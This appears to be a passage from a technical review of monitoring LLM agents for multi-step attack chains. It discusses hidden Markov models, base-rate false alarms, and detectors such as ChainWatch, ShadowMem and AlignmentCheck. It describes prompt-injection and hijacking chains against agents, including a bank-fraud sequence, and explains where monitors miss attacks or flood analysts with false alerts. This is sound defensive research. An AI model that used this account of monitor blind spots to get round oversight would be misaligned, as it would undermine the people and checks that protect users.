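Reconnaissance appears in only one of the 36 attacks that Brodt and colleagues coded, yet it makes up most of the traffic to Ollure, the honeypot that Elzer and colleagues built. Much of this difference arises because a honeypot mainly records visitors looking for a way in, and Brodt and colleagues don't count that activity.

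Zenity's attack on its replica of a customer service agent still shows more clearly than anything observed in use that an agent's answers can guide a later theft. The honeypots are better evidence that strangers routinely look for exposed AI systems. Neither shows how often such probing leads to an attack. Measuring that would require records from the same target covering both the first questions and the eventual attack.

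## Monitoring whole sessions for attack chains

A company that logs its agent's tool calls can look for attacks with a per-call check, which judges each message or call by itself, or a session-level monitor, which judges the sequence of calls in one use of the agent. The session-level monitor seems better suited to attack chains, because it can detect that a confidential file went to a stranger even if reading files and sending mail are both routine. Engineers who defend ordinary networks have built such monitors for decades. They found ways to connect scattered events, but also learned that most alarms are false when attacks are rare.

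### What intrusion detection learned about sequences

One break-in can set off many alerts, mixed in with alerts about harmless events. Alert correlation groups the alerts that probably belong to the same attack. *Hybrid Intrusion Detection and Prediction multiAgent System HIDPAS* (2009) describes a system that did this with a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one event depends on others. In the two sets of results the paper compares, the system linked unrelated attacks at rates of 6.3% and 1.3%, and missed real links at rates of 4.5% and 0%.

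A hidden Markov model treats the stages of an attack as something the defender can't see. The defender sees only events, such as a login or a file being opened, and infers the stages from them. The model needs the probability π that an attack begins in each stage, the probability *a* that one stage follows another, and the probability *b* that a stage produces a given event. Stages *s*₁, …, *s*_T then produce events *o*₁, …, *o*_T with probability

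π(*s*₁) *b*(*s*₁, *o*₁) × *a*(*s*₁, *s*₂) *b*(*s*₂, *o*₂) × … × *a*(*s*_(T−1), *s*_T) *b*(*s*_T, *o*_T).

The monitor looks for the series of stages that makes this product largest. Suppose an intruder in the reconnaissance stage stays there with probability 0.7 and moves on to theft with probability 0.2. If both stages are equally likely to involve opening a file, the best guess after the intruder opens one is that reconnaissance is continuing. But suppose the next event is an outgoing email. Theft produces one half the time and reconnaissance only 2% of the time, and theft is followed by more theft with probability 0.9. The most probable explanation is now that theft had already begun when the file was opened. A check that looks at each call separately can't use a later event to reinterpret an earlier one.

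Narayan and colleagues report that Holgado and colleagues used such a model to reliably predict an intrusion's next stage in real time from a series of alerts.

A provenance graph records what each program on a computer interacted with. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that the graph's nodes are running programs, files and network connections, and that each link is a timestamped interaction, such as a program reading a file. An analyst who starts from a stolen file can follow the links back to the program that read it and to whatever started that program. Orthrus, a system that uses these graphs, cut the number of nodes an analyst had to inspect from thousands to between 41 and 123. Companies have been slow to adopt such systems despite their nearly perfect reported accuracy. Somebody still has to work out what each flagged graph means.

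Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, applied the idea to agents by representing each session as a graph. Each tool call is a node, and links connect consecutive calls as well as calls that pass data to each other. Zavrak measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (guessing would give 0.5). Detectors that used the graph reached 0.917, while simpler ones that pooled the text of all the calls and ignored their order reached 0.975.

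Order may still be useful against attack chains. Most of the attacks in these data altered both the inputs and the outputs of tool calls, so they could often be detected from the text alone. The attacked sessions also came from a single model and the harmless ones from eight, so a detector may have partly learned to recognise the model. Order should matter more when every call looks harmless, as in the sequences Li and colleagues built for STAC.

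### Why most alerts would be false

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, published in 2000, Axelsson argued that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit what an intrusion detector can achieve. If a share *p* of sessions is malicious, and a detector flags a share *d* of malicious sessions and a share *f* of harmless ones, the share of its alerts that are real is

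*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million sessions, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks but also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. The attack rate is an assumption, since nobody has published a measured one for agents.

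Requiring two signals of the same quality greatly reduces false alarms if the signals are independent. Both then fire on only one harmless session in 10,000, but the monitor misses about five more attacks.

| Rule for raising an alert | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent signals | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two signals, where the second also fires on 30% of the first one's false alarms | 90 | 3,000 | 3% |

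Two signals from one session are seldom independent, because the same unusual task can set off both. For example, an employee might ask an agent to collect the year's contracts and send them to an outside accountant. One detector flags the sensitive files and another flags the outgoing data, but both are reacting to the same request. The last row of the table shows how quickly this overlap removes the benefit of combining signals. An operating system log would give the defender a second record of the session, but it would record the same unusual task. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports that earlier work never paired the two kinds of record on the same sessions, so nobody could compare them directly.

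This problem has persisted through several generations of detectors. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, writes that data-mining methods failed at intrusion detection because they couldn't get false alarms below about one in a thousand. Even at that rate, only 9% of alerts in the example above would be real. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers had expected. The developers preferred having analysts sort through the alerts to risking missed attacks. This works less well for agents, since an attack can be over before an analyst opens the alert.

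Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the effect on agents. They first examined eleven published evaluations of detectors. In the test sets that mixed attacked and normal sessions, 16% to 86% of the samples were attacks or anomalies, and none of the evaluations varied that share. They then trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial agent sessions. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about twelve false alerts for every real one. If 0.1% were attacks, only four alerts in a thousand would be real.

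The detector's results depended as much on the kind of harmless session as on the number. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions designed to resemble attacks. At the 2% attack rate, 11.7% of its alerts would be for real attacks if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. A company whose employees often do unusual but legitimate work should therefore expect worse results than a published average suggests.

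### ChainWatch and the new payee

ChainWatch, which Narayan and colleagues proposed in July 2026, would apply a hidden Markov model to MCP tool calls. It would sit between the agent and its servers and turn every call into 20 numbers. Five of them encode the type of action, such as reading, writing or using the network. The others cover the sensitivity of the inputs, the movement of data between calls and servers, the timing, and signs of tampering in the output. The model would then assign each call to one of the six stages of the MCP kill chain, and five rules would search the last ten calls for:

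- reconnaissance followed directly by access to sensitive data;
- sensitive data in use across two or more servers;
- a late-stage read followed within five calls by a network call that carries the data away;
- a jump of two or more stages;
- a change to configuration at a late stage.

The read-and-send rule and the configuration rule would block the pending call, while the other three would ask a person to review the session.

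Narayan and colleagues present this as a design specification. They traced five attacks through it by hand, using illustrative feature values, and have not yet estimated the model's probabilities. They say a proper test needs labelled sessions in which harmless-looking calls build towards an attack, and that no existing benchmark provides them. AgentDrift, released in September, partly fills this gap, though its sessions are artificial.

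In one of the five examples, a bank fraud, the attacker uses a customer's banking agent to check the balance, list the payees, add a new payee and transfer money to it. ChainWatch would assign these calls to stages 1, 2, 4 and 6. The jump from 2 to 4 would trigger a warning, and then the monitor would block the transfer.

A customer who pays a plumber for the first time makes the same four calls in the same order. The attack differs in who owns the new account and whether the customer meant to pay, and neither fact appears in the sequence of calls. If one session in a hundred involves a new payee, flagging this pattern alone gives the monitor a false-alarm rate of about 1%. At the attack rate assumed above, the bank would stop about 10,000 honest payments per million sessions to catch at most 100 frauds.

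ChainWatch's design makes this problem worse because all six of its hidden stages are stages of an attack, so the model would have to assign even an honest session to them. It would often classify harmless calls as trust building, which it identifies by benign patterns and low sensitivity. Adding a stage for ordinary work would let the model compare how well ordinary work and an attack each fit the session, but estimating how often honest users make each sequence of calls would require records of real sessions.

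Tracing by hand also hides ambiguities that working code would expose. The rule meant to block the bank transfer requires a read at a late stage, but the only reads in the example are at stages 1 and 2. In an example about a messaging service, the only rule that fires issues warnings, yet Narayan and colleagues report a critical alert.

### An email detector built around stages

In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) built and tested a detector based on attack stages, using 461,640 submissions to a Microsoft contest in which people tried to hijack an email assistant. The records show whether the assistant retrieved each email, whether the email got past the defences, whether the assistant called a tool, and whether the recipient and content were what the attacker wanted. Only 0.72% of submissions met all of these conditions.

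Hashmi and colleagues tested their detectors in two ways. In one test, they divided the contest submissions at random between training and testing. In the other, they trained on the contest's first phase and tested on its second, which is closer to how a company would use a detector. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of cases found. A perfect detector scores 1.

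| Outcome to predict | Random split | First phase to second phase |
|---|---|---|
| The email gets past the defences | 0.821 | 0.457 |
| The assistant calls a tool | 0.527 | 0.077 |
| The attack succeeds completely | 0.167 | 0.000 |

Random splits overstate a detector's performance because similar emails end up in both the training and the test data, so the detector can succeed by recognising a template. Zavrak found the same problem with tool calls. A detector given only tool names and other surface details reached an AUROC of 0.898 with a random split, but 0.640 when the test contained new tasks.

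Detectors transfer even less well to a different benchmark. None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing on recorded runs from AgentDojo, although the same types of detector scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo. Some had evidently learned patterns that came from how the AgentDrift data were made. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74.2% of AgentDrift's harmless training sessions but only 4.6% of the attacked ones.

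Hashmi and colleagues also conclude that later stages are easier to predict. Once the assistant had called a tool, their detector predicted whether the recipient was the one the attacker had chosen with an F1 score of 0.939, even in the second phase. It scored 0.053 when predicting whether an email that had passed the defences would lead to a tool call.

These results don't establish that later stages are more predictable. F1 depends on how common the outcome is, so a detector that always answered yes would score about 0.94 if the recipient was correct in 89% of cases. AUROC doesn't have this weakness, and by that measure the tool call is more predictable (0.704) than the recipient (0.625). Checking the recipient at the later stage still makes sense, because the address is available and the email hasn't been sent.

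The stages added little to the finished detector. The detector also compared the user's request with the instructions in the email, which might, for example, call for sending a message when the user had only asked for a summary. With a strict limit on false alarms, its average F1 score across five benchmarks was 0.386 with these comparisons alone and 0.406 with the stages added, a difference well within the variation between runs. The best of five existing detectors scored 0.216.

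Training on difficult harmless examples had a much larger effect. A simpler detector trained mainly on attacks flagged 65.2% of a set of harmless texts that mention instructions or security. After training on similar harmless texts, it flagged 0.6%, while its F1 score on one set of attacks fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. But the full detector with its strict limit found 2.33% of the attacks in a collection from NVIDIA. GPT-4.1-mini, which had no special training, found 75.16% of them with about as many false alarms.

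The study models an attack as a chain, but its detector evaluates one email at a time. It estimates how far each email will get and doesn't connect an exploratory email on Monday to a theft on Tuesday.

### A monitor that keeps notes

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ShadowMem, which keeps its own security notes during a session. Before each tool call, a language model updates the notes from the latest events. The same model then acts as a judge, reading the notes and approving or rejecting the call. Because the judge reads short notes instead of the full transcript, the total work grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls rather than with the square of that number.

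They first tested ShadowMem on STAC attacks against an agent running on GPT-5.1, with the small open model Qwen3-4B as monitor.

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Trained judge reading the transcript | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Notes and judge, untrained | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Notes and judge, trained | 8.3% | 94.4% |

The untrained version stopped every attack by rejecting everything, which shows that a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. The trained version did well on both measures, but the test was small. Wang and colleagues used 70 of their 88 harmless tasks for training, which leaves 18, so the 94.4% completion rate means 17 were completed. The attack percentages are consistent with 24 attacks, two of which succeeded. With so few cases, the true rates of successful attacks and of interrupted harmless tasks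 could each be as high as 27%. Even if the measured rates are exact, interrupting 5.6% of harmless tasks would produce about 600 false alarms for every real one when one task in 10,000 is an attack.

The second test used indirect injections, including a persistent attack from AgentLAB, which several of the same researchers built. That attack succeeded between 92.9% and 98.2% of the time against three undefended agents and never against agents with ShadowMem. ShadowMem reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by less than three percentage points. However, the researchers split the cases at random between training and testing, and the training half included the same kinds of attack. Hashmi and colleagues' results suggest that ShadowMem would do worse against a new kind.

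These tests don't establish that a monitor needs to remember the whole session. In the STAC test, the judge without notes also saw the earlier calls, so the comparison shows the value of good notes over a long transcript. In the injection test, IPIGuard, a defence that filters each tool's output before the agent reads it, held the persistent attack's success rate to between zero and 3.6%. ShadowMem's main advantage over IPIGuard was that it interfered less with ordinary work on two of the three agents.

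The notes record the user's intent and any resemblance to known attack patterns, and which matters more depends on the attacker. When the attack came from planted text, removing the user's intent raised the attack success rate from 0.7% to 7.5%, while removing the attack patterns raised it only to 1.4%. In the STAC test, where the attacker is the user, removing the patterns weakened the defence more. This makes sense, because comparing an action with the user's request can't expose an attack that the request is part of. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a monitor whose attack patterns are seven predefined chains, such as data theft and credential harvesting, whereas ShadowMem learns from labelled examples what to remember.

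Abbasi and colleagues also tested Meta's AlignmentCheck, another monitor that relies on the user's intent. It gives a language model the original request and the steps taken so far, and the model judges whether the newest step serves a goal that didn't come from the user. Without training on either benchmark, AlignmentCheck reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the AgentDojo runs where the trained detectors performed at about chance. With Llama 3.3 as the judging model, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged almost as many hijacked runs and only 3.8% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were attacks, about a third of the alerts from the Claude version would be real on AgentDojo, but only one in eighteen on AgentDrift.

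### Is reconnaissance a usable warning sign?

An alarm during reconnaissance would be valuable because it could come before anything is stolen. But a warning sign is only useful if it is much more common in attacks than in honest sessions. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is an attack, and that 90% of attacks and 60% of honest sessions include a request for the agent's tool list. Seeing that request raises the probability of an attack only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000. If half of all attacks but only one in 2,000 honest sessions send a confidential document to an unknown address, seeing that raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 9%.

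Reconnaissance in practice probably looks more like the first case. Under MCP, the software around an agent requests the list of available tools so that the model can choose one, and ChainWatch treats this request as a sign of reconnaissance. Programming agents also routinely list folders and read configuration files, so operators would soon switch off a monitor that raised an alarm each time.

This mistake also occurs in investigations of ordinary computers. Zheng and colleagues examined reports on suspicious activity that a language model wrote for an earlier system, OCR-APT. The model described vmstat and lsof, standard commands for checking what a computer is doing, as reconnaissance. In one data set, its final report assigned only 3 of 16 known traces of the attack to the correct stage. Zheng and colleagues' own system compares each event with a record of normal activity on the same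 computers, and this comparison improved its reports more than anything else they tested.

The same approach could make reconnaissance a better sign of an attack when an agent has a narrow job. Customers who write to a service mailbox rarely need the names of the agent's internal files, so an email that makes the agent send out a list of them, as in Zenity's attack, deserves attention. Users of a general office assistant ask for so many different things that the monitor has a much weaker baseline for comparison.

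A session with no visible reconnaissance may still contain an attack. The attacker may have read public documentation, practised on a copy of the product or asked questions in an earlier session, and a model can review which tools it has without calling any of them.

ShadowMem suggests using early steps as context for later decisions. In one example, the attacker has the agent find a confidential strategy document, look up a contact at another company and email the document to them. The judge approves the search and the lookup, then rejects the email because the notes from those steps show that the document is confidential and the contact is an outsider. In the STAC tests, the first warning came on average 0.06 turns before the harmful action, so ShadowMem mostly recognised attacks when the harmful call was about to happen. Waiting this long avoids an alarm for every file search, but it leaves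 only one chance to stop the attack, and the attacker may already have learned something from the earlier steps.

A decoy could give a clearer early sign. Brodt and colleagues list canary tokens as a defence against the final stage of an attack. These are unique markers placed in sensitive data or prompts so that the defender can tell when someone reads or sends them. A marked document that no legitimate task requires could also reveal exploration, although an agent might open it simply because a user has asked it to search an entire drive.

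### Limiting what an agent can reveal or do

None of the 21 classes of defence that Brodt and colleagues review targets reconnaissance, but several measures that they assign to other stages limit what an attacker could find or do, even if no monitor notices the reconnaissance. The cost ratings in the table are their judgements, not measurements.

| Measure | What it does | Loss of usability | Work to install | Upkeep |
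|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege tool access | Gives the agent only the tools needed for the current step | Medium | High | Medium |
| Component isolation | Keeps sensitive data behind a separate component | Low | Medium | High |
| Data minimisation | Has a trusted model pass on only the data a task requires | Medium | High | Medium |
| User confirmation | Asks a person to approve high-impact actions and changes to memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
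| Sandboxing | Runs the agent's actions in an isolated environment | High | High | Low |

In the hypothetical office example, least-privilege access would stop the assistant from searching the shared drive while it sorts incoming mail. The planted text could still contain instructions to explore, but the assistant would find little. Hiding only the tool list would achieve less, since the attacker in Zang and colleagues' experiment did nearly as well with invented tool descriptions.

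Such limits work without distinguishing attackers from honest users, so their effectiveness doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. But they hinder honest users who need the restricted function. Someone must also decide which tools and data each task requires, which is easy for an agent that pays approved suppliers and hard for one that handles whatever its user asks. A cautious data minimiser may withhold a fact the agent needs for its answer. Brodt and colleagues conclude that every defence strong enough to count as prevention significantly reduces usability.

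Asking for confirmation is often a reasonable compromise. If the bank asked about every new payee, it would interrupt the same 10,000 honest customers as ChainWatch would. But the customer already knows the answer, whereas an analyst would have to investigate. The bank has to ask through a channel the agent doesn't control, such as its own app, in case someone else is using the agent. Brodt and colleagues still classify confirmation as reducing the risk rather than preventing the attack, because people make mistakes.

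Limits can also make a monitor more useful. Suppose the office assistant can send mail outside the firm only through one controlled tool, which 5% of honest sessions and every attack use. If a monitor examined only those sessions, with the same 95% detection and 1% false alarm rates as before, it would raise about 500 false alarms in a million sessions instead of 9,999, and 16% of its alerts would be real. The improvement would be smaller if honest sessions that send documents to outsiders look more like attacks than other honest sessions do. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged such lookalikes more often.
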